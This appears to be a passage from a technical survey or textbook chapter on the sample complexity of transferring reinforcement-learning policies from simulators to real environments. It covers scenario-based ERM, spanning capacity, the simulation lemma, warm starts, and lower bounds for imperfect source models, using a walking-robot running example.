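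Before any policy runs, the learner draws m scenarios, which is Ng and Jordan's term for an initial state paired with a list of H random numbers. Every candidate policy runs through the same m scenarios, and its score is its average reward over them. Nothing is random once the scenarios are drawn, so the score is a fixed function of the policy, which ordinary optimisation methods can maximise.

A scenario determines the outcome g(s, a, p) for every state, action and step. It is thus one of the "worlds" that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe, compressed into an initial state and H numbers, and also a compact trajectory tree. Outcomes in different branches are no longer independent, but each policy follows only one branch, so its score stays unbiased.

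Nearly the same bounds then hold as in supervised learning. For two actions and a policy class of VC dimension d, Ng and Jordan prove that the number of scenarios needed is polynomial in d, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. This number does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the dynamics.

This theorem bounds the number of scenarios but not the number of simulated steps, because the learner must still run each candidate it wants to score. Running a million candidates through 3,500 scenarios of twenty steps takes 70 billion steps, or about a day and a half on one graphics card at the simulation speed Naik and colleagues reported for their four-legged robot. The tree method would need more than 10²³ queries to do the same with complete trees.

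Scoring policies on scenarios can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Ng and Jordan prove this with a simple class in which each policy always takes one particular action. Every action leads to a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has value 0. They write the simulator so that each action loses on a different set of random numbers, which covers exactly half of the interval from 0 to 1. The sets are varied enough that, for any finite list of drawn numbers, some action's losing set contains none of them. That action wins in every scenario, so ERM gives it a score of 1, however many scenarios the learner draws.

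A different program for the same environment removes the problem by making all actions lose when p is at most 1/2. How much data suffices therefore depends on both Π and how the simulator is written. For infinite action sets, Ng and Jordan recover a polynomial bound by assuming that the simulated next state and the reward vary smoothly, and that the family of next-state functions the policies can produce is not too rich.

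Their experiments needed far less data than the theory requires. In a five-by-five grid with noisy moves, they scored all 65,536 policies that map eight observations to four moves, and found good ones using few scenarios. Scrambling the random numbers inside the simulator made the results slightly worse, as they had predicted. They also trained a simulated bicycle rider on thirty scenarios to reach a goal one kilometre away. Over ten training runs, the median distance ridden was between 0.995 and 1.07 km, whereas earlier work on the same simulator had reported about 7 km. With thirty scenarios, the ERM formula allows each score to be wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for the 65,536 grid policies.

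### Drawing the simulator itself

Scenarios sample the randomness within one simulator. Engineers who prepare a robot for an unknown floor also randomize the simulator's parameters, drawing a new friction or mass for each episode. Each episode is still a fixed function of the policy and numbers drawn beforehand, so ERM applies in the same way.

Wang and colleagues use this structure to split the error of a trained policy into two parts. The intrinsic error is the difference between the average reward over n training episodes and the expected reward in the training environment. The external error is the difference between the expected rewards in the training and test environments. For smooth dynamics, rewards and policies, the intrinsic error shrinks as 1/√n. The external error does not contain n.

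Their bound on the external part also grows with episode length. Let ζ be the largest difference between the next states that the two environments produce from the same state, action and noise. Let ν measure how strongly a small difference between two states carries over to the next step, after the policy has reacted to it. With undiscounted rewards, the bound is ζ times the sensitivity of the reward times a sum over the steps of the episode, which grows with ν. For twenty steps, that sum is 190 if ν = 1, about 370 if ν = 1.1, and about 13,000 if ν = 1.5. These are upper limits. A controller that corrects its errors may do far better, but one that amplifies them can fail completely on a floor that differs slightly from the simulated one.

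The smoothness assumptions exclude tabular problems, where a small change in a probability can switch the next state. Wang and colleagues note that the complexity term in their bound becomes hard to control there. Even where the assumptions hold, the bound gives little idea of how large the error is. In one simulation, they made the policy smoother in steps. A measure of its sensitivity fell by a factor of about 67, while the gap between training and test rewards fell only from 0.554 to 0.471.

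Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, prove a bound with the same structure for draws of physical parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

real cost ≤ average cost over N draws + estimation error + physics mismatch,

where cost is the negative of reward. The estimation error has two pieces. One measures how well the policy class can fit random noise, and the other is 2B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where B is the largest possible cost. The mismatch is the largest difference, over all policies in the class, between the expected cost under the simulator's distribution of parameters and under the real one. More draws reduce the estimation error only. If the simulator draws friction between 0.4 and 1.2 and the real floor is oily plastic, a million further draws from that range leave the mismatch as it was.

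The same team trained a robot arm to catch balls on a flat plate. Each simulated episode contained up to 200 balls, which differed in radius, friction and bounciness, and a single plate movement had to work for all of them. Without any training on the real robot, the policy trained with 200 balls caught the ball in 41 of 60 real trials. A policy trained on one ball at a time caught it in 8, and a hand-written rule caught it in 3.

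These results support the training method more than the bound. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the estimation error is 0.77 for ten draws and 0.17 for 200, yet ten balls already brought a clear improvement in simulation. The theorem also assumes that the cost of each draw depends only on that draw and the policy. In training, each plate movement depended on the states of all the balls, so their costs were not independent. The theorem therefore fits ERM over separate simulator runs better than the method Ren and colleagues used.

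### What ERM guarantees after a transfer

Trees, scenarios and parameter draws are all valid data items for ERM. With enough items, the policy with the best score is within ε of the best policy in Π, and the number needed depends on Π, not on the number of states. But this guarantee applies to the simulator that produced the items, which in a transfer problem is the source. Extending it to the target requires adding a mismatch term, which more source data can't reduce and which can't be measured without some information from the target. We also can't tell from ERM whether Π contains a controller that copes with the new floor.

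The alternative is to collect the data items in the target. Scenarios can't be collected on a real floor because it does not expose its random numbers. Trees need resets, and importance sampling needs A^H episodes for each one that a candidate can use. The number of target samples needed for each item therefore depends on the kind of access and on the class Π.

### What a reusable item costs with resets

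Building the whole tree is wasteful if no candidate ever follows most of its branches. Jia and colleagues modify the method of Kearns and colleagues by sampling only the branches that some policy in Π would take. Each such tree is a small deterministic MDP, so the spanning capacity, written C(Π), limits the number of state-action pairs at each of its steps. The tree then takes at most H·C(Π) queries. Multiplying by the number of trees gives an upper bound of order

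H · C(Π) · log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

A lower bound of order C(Π)·log(1/δ)/ε² matches the upper bound up to a factor of H·log|Π|. Jia and colleagues prove it by taking the deterministic MDP in which Π reaches the most state-action pairs at one step and making those C(Π) pairs the arms of a bandit, as Domingues and colleagues do at the leaves of their tree. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows every transition and can query any state. The upper bound needs only a local simulator, because its tree grows outward from states the learner has already reached.

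The table gives the spanning capacity of several classes. The last three rows concern a robot with two commands, 0 for "carry on" and 1 for "recovery step".

| Policy class | Spanning capacity | With H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any class, one-step problem, A = 10 | at most A | at most 10 |
| Every policy, S = 10,000 and A = 10 | at most min{A^H, SA} | at most 100,000 |
| A list of 1,000 policies | at most \|Π\| | at most 1,000 |
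| Recovery step in one posture, at one particular step | H + 1 | 21 |
| Recovery step in at most ℓ postures | order H^ℓ | order 400 for ℓ = 2 |
| Recovery step in one fixed posture number, at any chosen set of steps | order H² | order 400 |

The value is H + 1 because a candidate either gives 0 throughout an episode or gives the other command at exactly one of the H steps. Step h of the tree therefore has at most h + 1 branches, so a tree of twenty steps takes at most 230 queries, compared with about 2 million for the full tree with two commands. With 10,000 possible postures at each step, the class has 200,000 members, and about 3,200 trees are enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They take about 740,000 queries, as many transitions as in 37,000 episodes. With ten times as many postures, each tree would stay the same size and the number of trees would grow by only about 15%.

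So with resets, the spanning capacity determines the sample complexity up to modest factors, and it depends only on Π, as the VC dimension does for classifiers. Li extends the result to infinite classes with the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two actions. He also proves that the spanning capacity is the worst-case value, over all MDPs, of coverability, which depends on the environment as well as on the class.

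This parallel with the VC dimension is limited, because the spanning capacity can be exponentially large for a class that is easy to learn in supervised learning. That is why the engineer's list of a million controllers saved no samples in the tree example.

### What changes without resets

If the transitions are deterministic, a learner with online access can return to any state by repeating the actions that led there. It can therefore explore the same pruned tree one path at a time, and Jia and colleagues obtain the same upper and lower bounds as with a generative model. If the transitions are random, repeating the actions may lead to a different state, and the bounds for the two kinds of access differ.

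Their hard example consists of 2^(2H) combination locks, one of which the environment picks at random for each episode. In a small fraction ε of the locks, a controller that gives the right command at every step earns a reward with probability 3/4, and a single wrong command lowers that to 1/2. In all the other locks, the probability is 1/2 whatever the commands. The states look the same on the right path and off it, so the learner can't tell which path it is on during the episode. It gets only one reward, at the end, which isn't enough to tell a probability of 3/4 from 1/2.

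A learner that can reset would retry the same lock, but an online learner has to wait for that lock to come up again by chance. With H = 20 there are about 10¹² locks, and the learner should expect to go about a million episodes before any lock repeats. Comparing different locks doesn't help much either, because the policies in the class differ from one another on a large share of the states.

For any whole number ℓ from 2 to H, Jia and colleagues construct a class of this kind whose spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2). Any online learner needs at least of order

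min{1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)}

episodes for it. Setting ℓ = √H and ε = 2^(−√H) makes the requirement exponential in H, while the spanning capacity is only 2 to the power of order √H·log H. The number of episodes then grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity, the horizon and 1/ε.

The theorem separates online learning from learning with resets only at high accuracy, when ε is much smaller than 1/H. The construction needs ε to be at most of order 1/H, and at that upper end 1/ε^ℓ is about H^ℓ. This is below the limit on the spanning capacity, so the lower bound no longer rules out a polynomial. In the robot example, ε = 0.1 is larger than 1/H = 0.05, so the theorem does not show that online learning must be harder than learning with resets. The theorem also applies only when H is sufficiently large, and it concerns a class built to be difficult. Jia and colleagues use a probabilistic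 argument to prove that this class exists, without writing it down.

For many natural policy classes, online learning needs only a polynomial number of episodes. Jia and colleagues identify a sufficient condition, the sunflower property. It requires a small core of K policies such that any stretch of an episode a candidate policy can produce either can also be produced by some core policy or passes through one of at most D special states belonging to that candidate. The learner collects episodes with the core policies and reweights them, as in importance sampling, but the variance scales with K instead of A^H. It separately estimates what happens after the special states that the robot reaches often, and it can neglect those that the robot almost never reaches.

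The resulting method, POPLER, needs a number of episodes of order

(1/ε² + H·D⁶·C(Π)/ε⁴) · K² · log(|Π|/δ),

up to logarithmic factors. All the recovery-step classes in the table have K and D polynomial in H. The learner can check the condition before the robot moves, because it involves only the states, the actions and Π, although the check may take a great deal of computation. It must hold together with a small spanning capacity, since Jia and colleagues show that neither property is enough alone. The dependence on ε is also worse than with resets: halving ε multiplies the dominant term by sixteen instead of four.

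Nobody has yet found a property of Π that is both necessary and sufficient for efficient online learning, where the robot can only run episodes on the new floor. Such a property would be the counterpart to the VC dimension in classification. Li lists the question as an open problem.

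## What does starting from the old policy or value function save?

So far, every learner has started on the new floor with no preference among its candidates. But an engineer usually has a controller that already walks in the simulator, and often the value function learned with it. How much these help depends first on how well the old controller walks on the new floor before any further training.

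### How much value the old policy can lose

The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to 2002 work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. The lemma measures the change in dynamics by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here, ε′ is the largest total variation distance between the source's and target's next-state distributions over all state-action pairs.

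To derive the lemma, imagine one robot in each environment, both running the same policy from the same posture. Two distributions at total variation distance ε′ have 1 − ε′ of their probability in common. We can therefore link the random draws so that both robots move to the same next posture with probability at least 1 − ε′. While their postures agree, the policy gives them the same command, so after t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε′)^t. Once they part, at worst one robot earns the full reward at every remaining step and the other earns nothing. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the two values differ by at most

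Σ [1 − (1 − ε′)^t] ≤ ε′ · H(H − 1)/2,

where the sum runs over t = 0, …, H − 1. The right-hand side is of order H²ε′. If a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one, the same argument gives γε′/(1 − γ)², which is the form that Joshi and Chowdhary use.

The left-hand sum is Lobel and Parr's bound, and the right-hand side is the older version. The table compares them for the walking robot. The robot earns one unit of reward per upright step here, so the bounds are in steps out of twenty.

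| Largest distance ε′ at any pair | Older bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.19 steps | 0.19 steps |
| 0.01 | 1.9 steps | 1.8 steps |
| 0.05 | 9.5 steps | 7.2 steps |
| 0.1 | 19 steps | 11.2 steps |
| 0.2 | 38 steps | 15.1 steps |

The older bound can exceed the length of the episode because it counts the two robots as diverging again after they have already diverged. No bound that uses only ε′ can improve on the newer one. If the robot never falls in one environment, but in the other it falls with probability ε′ at every step and can't get up, the difference in value is exactly the figure in the right-hand column.

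The lemma limits how much any one policy's value changes between the two environments, which also limits how far the old policy falls short of the best policy for the new floor. The old policy is optimal in the source, so another policy can beat it in the target only if the old policy's value drops or the other policy's value rises. The lemma limits each change, so the shortfall is at most twice the figure in the table. To guarantee a loss of at most two steps (ε = 0.1 on the scale used here), ε′ must be below about 0.0054 at every one of the robot's 100,000 state-action pairs.

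Real changes of floor will rarely meet this condition, even when the controller still works well, because total variation distance counts a shift to a neighbouring posture as much as a shift to a fall. If the robot moves almost deterministically and slightly lower friction always shifts its next posture by one bin, the distance at that state-action pair is 1 and the lemma gives no guarantee.

The lemma also counts errors at state-action pairs the policy never visits. The exact difference between the two values is a sum over the steps of an episode. Each term is the difference between the expected future value under the source's dynamics and under the target's, averaged over the pairs the policy visits in the target. Large errors in dynamics therefore don't affect the result at pairs the policy never visits in the target, or where all possible next states are equally good.

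*Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity* (Bossens and Sobey, 2022) bounds the loss from reusing a policy in a task with the same rewards but different dynamics. If the policy is near-optimal in one task, its extra loss in the other is at most the extra time it spends in states where it acts badly, weighted by what it loses in each. For example, a controller that handles deep forward leans poorly can be excellent on vinyl, where it seldom leans that far, and fail on oil, where it often does. The proof assumes that the controller acts badly in the same states in both tasks, although new dynamics can also change which command is best.

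### Having the best policy without knowing it

The engineer can also skip these bounds and run the old controller on the new floor for about 740 episodes, enough to measure its value to within 0.05. If the measured value is 0.95 or more, the true value is almost certainly at least 0.9. No policy can earn more than 1, so the controller is then within 0.1 of the best, and the engineer has a PAC guarantee without trying any other policy.

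If the measured value is 0.5, the test doesn't show whether a better controller exists. The floor may be so slippery that no controller does better, or another controller might reach 0.8. Suppose the learner now starts from the old controller and keeps improving it.

The usual upper bounds have no term for the quality of the starting policy or value function, so a better start doesn't improve them. The size of UCBVI's bonuses, for instance, doesn't depend on the policy brought from the simulator, and using that policy for the first episode would change only one episode out of millions. A sharper analysis might still give a better bound for a good start, so we need a lower bound to show that some of the samples are unavoidable.

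Consider a bandit whose ten arms are the robot's commands, with a reward of 1 if the robot stays upright. The old controller's command succeeds with probability 0.5, and we even let the learner know this number exactly. There are ten versions of the problem:

- In the original version, each of the other nine commands succeeds with probability just under 0.4. The old command is the best and the only one within ε = 0.1 of the best.
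- In each of the other versions, one of those nine commands succeeds with probability just over 0.6. Only that command is now acceptable.

With δ = 0.05, the learner must return the old command with probability at least 0.95 in the original version and at most 0.05 in every other. As in the earlier bandit proof, only trials of the altered command distinguish an altered version from the original. Each such trial provides information equal to the relative entropy between success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, about 0.081. The learner needs a total of 0.9 · log 19, or about 2.65, to meet both probability requirements. In the original version, it must therefore try each of the nine commands about 33 times on average, or about 290 trials in all, even though it starts with the right answer.

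For small ε, each trial gives about 8ε² of information, so the total number of trials is of order A/ε², the same as for a learner with no starting command. Starting with the best command, whose success rate is known, saves the trials needed to test one command out of ten.

A learner that kept the old command without trying the others would be right in the original version but wrong in the other nine, and it would never find out. To meet the PAC guarantee, a learner needs samples to confirm that its policy is the best, even if it already has the best one.

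An engineer who only needs a controller that does no worse on the new floor than the old one can use the old one without further training. A warm start also brings more reward during training, which the PAC count does not include. Researchers often measure the gain at the start of the new task, called the "jumpstart". Bossens and Sobey prefer the average reward over the whole time spent on a task, because a rapid early improvement can give way to stagnation.

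### What a reference policy can replace

The bandit has only one state, but *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound for full MDPs. The learner has a reference policy μ, such as one from a simulator, and online access to the target. It may run μ, ignore it, or combine it with any kind of exploration.

The concentrability C* measures the quality of the reference μ. It is the largest factor, over all state-action pairs and steps, by which an optimal policy visits a pair more often than μ does. C* = 1 therefore means that μ visits every pair exactly as often as the optimal policy.

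The ratio C* can grow quickly over an episode. Suppose μ gives the best command with probability 0.9 at each step and one mistake takes the robot off the best path for good. By the twentieth command, μ is still on the path in only about 12% of episodes, so C* is about 8. If the probability is 0.5 instead, C* is about a million. If μ is deterministic and the new floor requires even one command that μ never gives, C* is infinite. A controller from a simulator therefore needs some randomness in its commands before this theory can predict any savings from starting with it.

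A small C* helps because the learner can compute a policy from recorded episodes of μ alone. PEVI-ADV, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair, whereas UCBVI adds a bonus. The penalty is largest for pairs with few visits. With high probability, the true value of the returned policy is at least its penalised estimate, which is at least as high as the penalised estimate of the optimal policy. The shortfall is therefore at most the sum of the errors and penalties along the optimal policy's path, where a small C* ensures that μ has collected data. A lack of data on other pairs does not increase this bound.

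When the dynamics vary by step and ε is very small, this takes on the order of HSC*/ε² episodes on the scale used here. The number of actions A does not appear in this expression. The number of states S does, because the optimal policy may pass through every posture, and the learner needs data on at least one command in each.

The lower bound shows that no cleverer use of μ can remove S. Any learner needs of order

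HS · min{C*, A} / ε²

episodes in the worst case, if C* is at least 2. (With C* almost exactly 1, earlier work had already achieved a faster rate.) The proof builds an MDP containing HS separate bandits, one for each combination of state and step. The best arm always lies among the first K arms, where K is the smaller of C* and A, and μ picks uniformly among those K. The learner thus knows from μ which arms are plausible, but it must still try all K of them in every bandit.

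With K = 2, the robot's reference policy reduces the number of episodes the formula gives at ε = 0.1 from 200 million to 40 million. Both figures still grow in proportion to S. Joshi and Chowdhary expect that the number of samples a warm-started learner needs will still scale with S × A. This is close to right for worst-case guarantees, where the factor S is unavoidable but a good reference can reduce the factor A to a small number.

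Offline learning from μ matches the bound when C* is below A, and an online learner that ignores μ matches it when C* is above A. This means that, in the worst case, no mixture of the two can do much better than the better one alone, a result that surprised Xie and colleagues.

Choosing between them requires knowing C*, which depends on the unknown best policy for the new floor. Checking whether C* is small means trying the commands that μ rarely gives, as in the ten-armed example.

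The proven advantage of the reference policy disappears at ordinary accuracies. The full guarantee for PEVI-ADV has a second term, H^4.5·SC*/ε on the scale used here, and for the robot this term is smaller than the first only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 0.1 and C* = 2, the second term is about 140 billion episodes, compared with 200 million for learning from scratch. The lower bound applies only when ε is at most 1/240 for a twenty-step episode.

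### A reference that is good only for the first steps

Mixing the two methods does help when μ is reliable early in an episode but not later. Xie and colleagues assume a bounded concentrability C up to some step h and make no assumption about later steps. Their algorithm, HOOVI, first runs μ for h steps in each episode and then explores with UCBVI-style bonuses from wherever the robot ends up. This gives a good policy for the remaining steps and a lower estimate of that policy's value. HOOVI then collects more episodes with μ and uses the penalty method to learn the first h steps.

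For small enough ε, the number of episodes, with rewards of up to 1 per step, is of order

[H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC²] / ε².

The saving depends on how long the reference stays reliable. The examples below use C = 2 and omit the common factor S/ε².

| Method | Reference good for 18 of 20 steps | Reference good for 10 of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HOOVI | 14,720 | 48,000 |
| Learning from scratch | 80,000 | 80,000 |
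| Recording μ, with random commands after step h | up to 1.6 million | up to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

In the last row, random commands ensure that the data include every command the optimal policy might need, but concentrability can then grow by a factor of ten with each further step. HOOVI avoids this by exploring deliberately, but its advantage is easily lost. If the reference is good for ten steps and C is 3 instead of 2, HOOVI's figure rises to 102,000 and learning from scratch needs less data. Both terms still contain S.

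Jump-Start RL, which Ikechukwu Uchendu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a practical method that also rolls in with an old policy and then explores. A guide policy handles the early phase, while a separate exploration policy learns online.

### Starting from optimistic values

A value function from the simulator gives the learner more information than a policy does, because it also scores commands that the old policy would not choose. If it assigns a command a very low value in some posture, the learner might never need to try that command in that posture.

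*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) shows when it is safe to start from an old value function. The learner receives a starting value U(s, a) for every state-action pair, and U(s, a) must be at least Q*(s, a), the reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The paper counts the time steps at which the learner's current behaviour is more than ε worse than optimal, so its figures are not directly comparable with counts of episodes.

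One of the algorithms they analyse, R-MAX, uses the starting value for a pair until the robot has visited it m times. It then switches to transition probabilities and rewards estimated from those visits. In each state, it takes the action with the highest current value. Let V*(s) be the value of the best action in state s. With high probability, that action's current value never falls below V*(s) − ε, so the learner never tries an action whose starting value is lower than that. The bound on the number of poor steps is of order

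S · N · V³ / (ε³(1 − γ)³),

up to logarithmic factors, where V is an upper limit on the starting values and N is the number of pairs with U(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − ε. Only pairs that look competitive at the start count towards N. If the simulator's values rule out eight of the ten commands in every posture, N is 20,000 instead of 100,000 and the bound is five times smaller.

But N can't be smaller than S, because the best command in each posture has a starting value of at least V*(s) and so always counts toward N. As with a reference policy, good starting values can remove the factor A but leave S. S appears a second time here because R-MAX estimates every entry of each transition distribution.

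Strehl and colleagues also analyse Delayed Q-learning, which lowers a state-action pair's value in steps of at least a fixed size and never raises it. Once the value falls below V*(s), the learner doesn't choose that action in s again. The number of updates therefore depends on how far the initial value U(s, a) is above V*(s), and the bound contains the sum of these gaps over all pairs instead of a count of pairs.

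If every starting value is exactly ε above V*(s), R-MAX gains nothing, because all SA state-action pairs still look competitive, but the bound for Delayed Q-learning is much smaller. With perfect starting values, the sum in that bound is zero, and the learner acts optimally from the first step regardless of S and A. For uninformative values, Strehl and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (SA/ε²) · log(S/δ) for learners that change their policy only in the state just visited.

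It is hard to ensure that U is never too low after the dynamics change. Suppose that in the simulator, from some posture, the learner stays upright for 14 more steps after a normal step and 10 after a wide one, but on oil the true figures are 12 and 16. The learner tries the normal step and lowers its value to 12, which is still above 10, so it never tries the wide step. It loses four steps each time it reaches this posture, however long it trains.

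Raising all the simulator's values by the bound in the simulation lemma prevents this. For ε′ = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 steps. The learner can then discard commands whose raised values are still too low. However, the engineer must know a limit on how much the dynamics have changed, and neither the old policy nor the old value function provides one.

### When learning makes a good start worse

The learners above keep a table with a separate estimate for every pair. Robot learning in practice usually replaces these tables with neural networks, and a common design is the actor-critic method. The critic estimates how good each command is under the current policy, and the actor shifts the policy towards commands with high estimates.

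With an exact critic and an exact actor, actor-critic learning becomes policy iteration, which behaves like Newton's method for solving equations and converges very quickly from a good starting point. Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, studied how errors in both the actor and the critic affect learning from a good start. They write the value of each new policy as the value after an exact update plus one error term from the critic and one from the actor, and track these terms across updates.

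If the errors are biased, meaning that they don't average to zero, the policy can remain some distance from the optimum no matter how good the starting point was. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on this distance.

A small critic error can cause such a loss. Suppose the old controller is optimal on the new floor, so keeping it would lose nothing, and in every posture a second command is worth 0.005 less in total reward. If the critic overrates the second command by 0.01, the actor switches to it. Over twenty steps, the policy loses 20 × 0.005 = 0.1, so a single update is enough to reach the maximum allowed loss of ε = 0.1.

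This limit applies to one family of algorithms and concerns convergence rather than the number of samples. Better critics would reduce it, but no algorithm can avoid the lower bound of Xie and colleagues.

Joshi and Chowdhary compared a warm-started learner with one that started from random parameters on three simulated robots. They changed the physics until the old controller could no longer produce stable movement by itself. For the two-legged "cheetah", for example, they raised the mass from 14 to 35 and cut the floor friction from 0.4 to 0.1. Both learners improved more slowly than Joshi and Chowdhary's proposed method, which also rewards the robot for reproducing movements from the source environment. They add that warm starts often fail in reinforcement learning, although similar ones work well in supervised learning.

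### Ten episodes from a language model

Some warm starts do work very well. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters, a text description of each task and used it to choose the actions for ten episodes. They then trained a standard learning algorithm on those episodes for 1,000 steps before it began to collect its own. The ten episodes came from the target environment, so they count as target samples. The method transferred the language model's general knowledge rather than a policy from a simulator.

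The experiments compared a warm-started learner with the same kind of learner without the warm start on six small benchmark tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, with five random seeds each. On four of the tasks, both learners found the optimal policy, and the warm-started learner needed between a tenth and a half as much data to do so. On the other two, neither found it, but the warm-started learner scored higher.

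The language model often played far from optimally, but its play helped because it visited useful states. Concentrability measures this kind of coverage, and Duong and colleagues make such coverage their main assumption. Pre-training on ten episodes of random actions, or of play by an untrained learner, helped much less. Adding the language model's episodes to the learner's data without pre-training was not enough.

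The lower bounds concern the hardest MDP of a given size, so these savings don't contradict them. The frozen lake has 16 squares and four moves, so SA is 64 and SA/ε² is 6,400 episodes at ε = 0.1. Duong and colleagues ran only 150 episodes on that task. On benchmarks this easy, the worst-case count doesn't predict how much data a learner needs, with or without a warm start.

A warm start can also hurt performance. When Duong and colleagues varied the number of language-model episodes on the balancing task, the warm-started learner did worse than the ordinary one in some settings. They suggest that the task may be so easy that the ordinary learner has little to gain from help. Seven-billion-parameter models were more sensitive to such settings than larger ones, although larger models gave no consistent advantage across the six tasks.

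## Can an almost correct source save nothing?

Besides the old controller and its value function, an engineer with a simulator has transition probabilities for every state-action pair, including pairs the old controller never visits. If these probabilities are nearly right for the new floor, a few real trials ought to be enough to correct the remaining errors.

A simulator's dynamics might match the target environment's exactly except at a few state-action pairs, or they might be slightly wrong at every pair. In the worst case, neither kind of source reduces the number of target samples needed by more than a constant factor.

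### One wrong pair

Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, studied a learner that starts with a complete model of the environment and can compute the best policy for it, or for any corrected version of it, as often as it likes. Only episodes in the real environment count as samples. Jiang wanted an algorithm whose number of episodes would depend on the number of wrong state-action pairs, the horizon H and 1/ε, but not on S or A.

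Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an ε-optimal policy with probability above 2/3 in a number of episodes polynomial in H and 1/ε, even if the source model is wrong at only one state-action pair.

Jiang illustrates the difficulty with a grid world. A robot can move in four directions, and a wall with one gate separates it from a reward. An episode ends when the robot hits an obstacle or reaches the reward. In the model the wall has no gate, so the model is correct for every move except the one through the gate.

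Suppose the wall has 1,000 segments and the gate could be in any of them. The model has the same solid wall wherever the real gate is, so it doesn't help the learner find the gate. Each episode ends at the first collision, so it tests only one segment. The learner needs about 670 episodes to identify the right segment with probability 2/3. A wall ten times as long takes ten times as many episodes, even if the learner knows that the model has exactly one error.

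In supervised learning, an error like this would hardly matter. A classifier that mislabels one of 100,000 equally likely photographs has an error rate of 0.00001. If that photograph came up often, the first few samples would reveal the mistake. But the robot's best policy goes through the gate in every episode, and a robot that doesn't know where the gate is almost never reaches it.

The grid world has no noise, so the number of episodes needed doesn't depend on ε. Jiang's proof uses a noisy version, the bandit from the earlier lower bounds, with a model that gives every action a success probability of 1/2. This model is wrong only about the one better action, yet finding that action still takes on the order of A/ε² episodes. Placing the bandit at the end of a tree of actions raises the number to about A^H/ε², and S is then also about A^H.

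The tree with the walking robot's figures is another example. A source that treats all the tree's leaf-action pairs alike is wrong at only one of them, by about 0.1, but the learner still needs about 8 million episodes at ε = 0.1. This source is the reference problem from the bandit proof, so the learner could have written it down without a simulator.

### A gate in the wrong place

The best value in the solid-wall model is 0, so a learner using this model has no reason to try any part of the wall. One might therefore accept only optimistic models, those whose best value is at least as high as the best value in reality.

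Jiang shows that this requirement is too weak. A model with a gate in the wrong place is wrong at two pairs, and its best value is as high as the real environment's. The robot walks to the false gate and hits the wall. Once the learner corrects this error, the model again has a solid wall, and the search continues with 999 segments instead of 1,000.

The learner could have made this model itself by drawing a gate on a random segment, so the model can't contain information about the real gate. Adding more false gates only delays the problem. If the model has fifty, the learner is back to the solid-wall case after fifty episodes.

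A model with fifty false gates and the real one would be useful, because the learner would find the reward within 51 episodes however long the wall is. Such a model stays optimistic after every correction, which is the condition that Jiang's algorithm for repairing a model relies on.

### A small error at every pair

The solid-wall model is wrong at only one state-action pair, but its total variation distance from the real dynamics there is 1, the largest possible. Perhaps a source would be more useful if its error were at most some small α at every pair.

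Qu and colleagues proved that even an almost correct source may not reduce the order of target samples needed, unless its distance α from the target is tiny. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step and α is between 48ε/H² and 1. Then for every algorithm, there are a source and a target whose dynamics differ by at most α at every state-action pair, and for which the algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² target transitions to get its average shortfall below ε. Learning from scratch takes the same order of samples.

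In the hard problem, an episode starts in one of S postures, chosen at random. At each step, the robot stays in that posture with probability 1 − 1/H, whatever the command. Otherwise, it moves permanently to either a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or one that gives no reward. In the source, these two outcomes are equally likely for every command. In the target, each posture has one special command that raises the probability of the rewarding state from 1/2 to 1/2 + γ.

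Since the robot leaves its posture with probability 1/H per step, the special command shifts only γ/H of the next-state probability. But the robot gets many chances to leave, and each successful exit can bring reward for many steps. These two effects multiply, so a shift of α per step can change the total reward by order H²α. This is why the threshold has H² in the denominator.

The source is the same whichever commands are special, so all information about which ones are special has to come from the target. This is true even if the learner knows the source's transition probabilities and α exactly.

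Qu and colleagues bound that information with a change of measure. They calculate the learner's chance of success as if its data came from a different distribution, then bound the error this causes. Suppose that someone picks the special command for each posture at random, and that the learner's target episodes come from the source without the learner knowing.

1. In this imaginary run, nothing the learner sees depends on the special commands. It picks the right one in a given posture with probability 1/A.
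2. Moving to the real target can raise this probability by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of data. Only trials of the special command contribute to that distance. Averaged over which command is special, it is at most γ√(2Nᵢ/(HA)), where Nᵢ is the expected number of steps the robot spends in posture i.
3. Averaging over all postures, with n target transitions in total, the learner picks a wrong command with probability at least 1/2 − γ√(2n/(HSA)).

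If n is at most HSA/(32γ²), the learner is wrong at least a quarter of the time. With γ = 48ε/H, the resulting loss is at least ε and the limit on n becomes H³SA/(73,728ε²).

For H = 20 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is α = 48 × 0.02/400 = 0.0024. With the robot's 100,000 state-action pairs, the formula H³SA/ε² gives 2 trillion transitions, but the theorem's large constant reduces the guaranteed minimum to 27 million, or about 1.4 million episodes. The robot would still need about six days of continuous walking, even though the source is never wrong by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

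An ε of 0.02 is very strict on this scale because it allows the robot to lose only one-fiftieth of a step per episode. The theorem covers only ε up to 1/48, so it doesn't apply to the looser goal of two steps used in earlier examples. Jiang's argument, which uses the tree, does apply to that goal.

### When is the old policy good enough?

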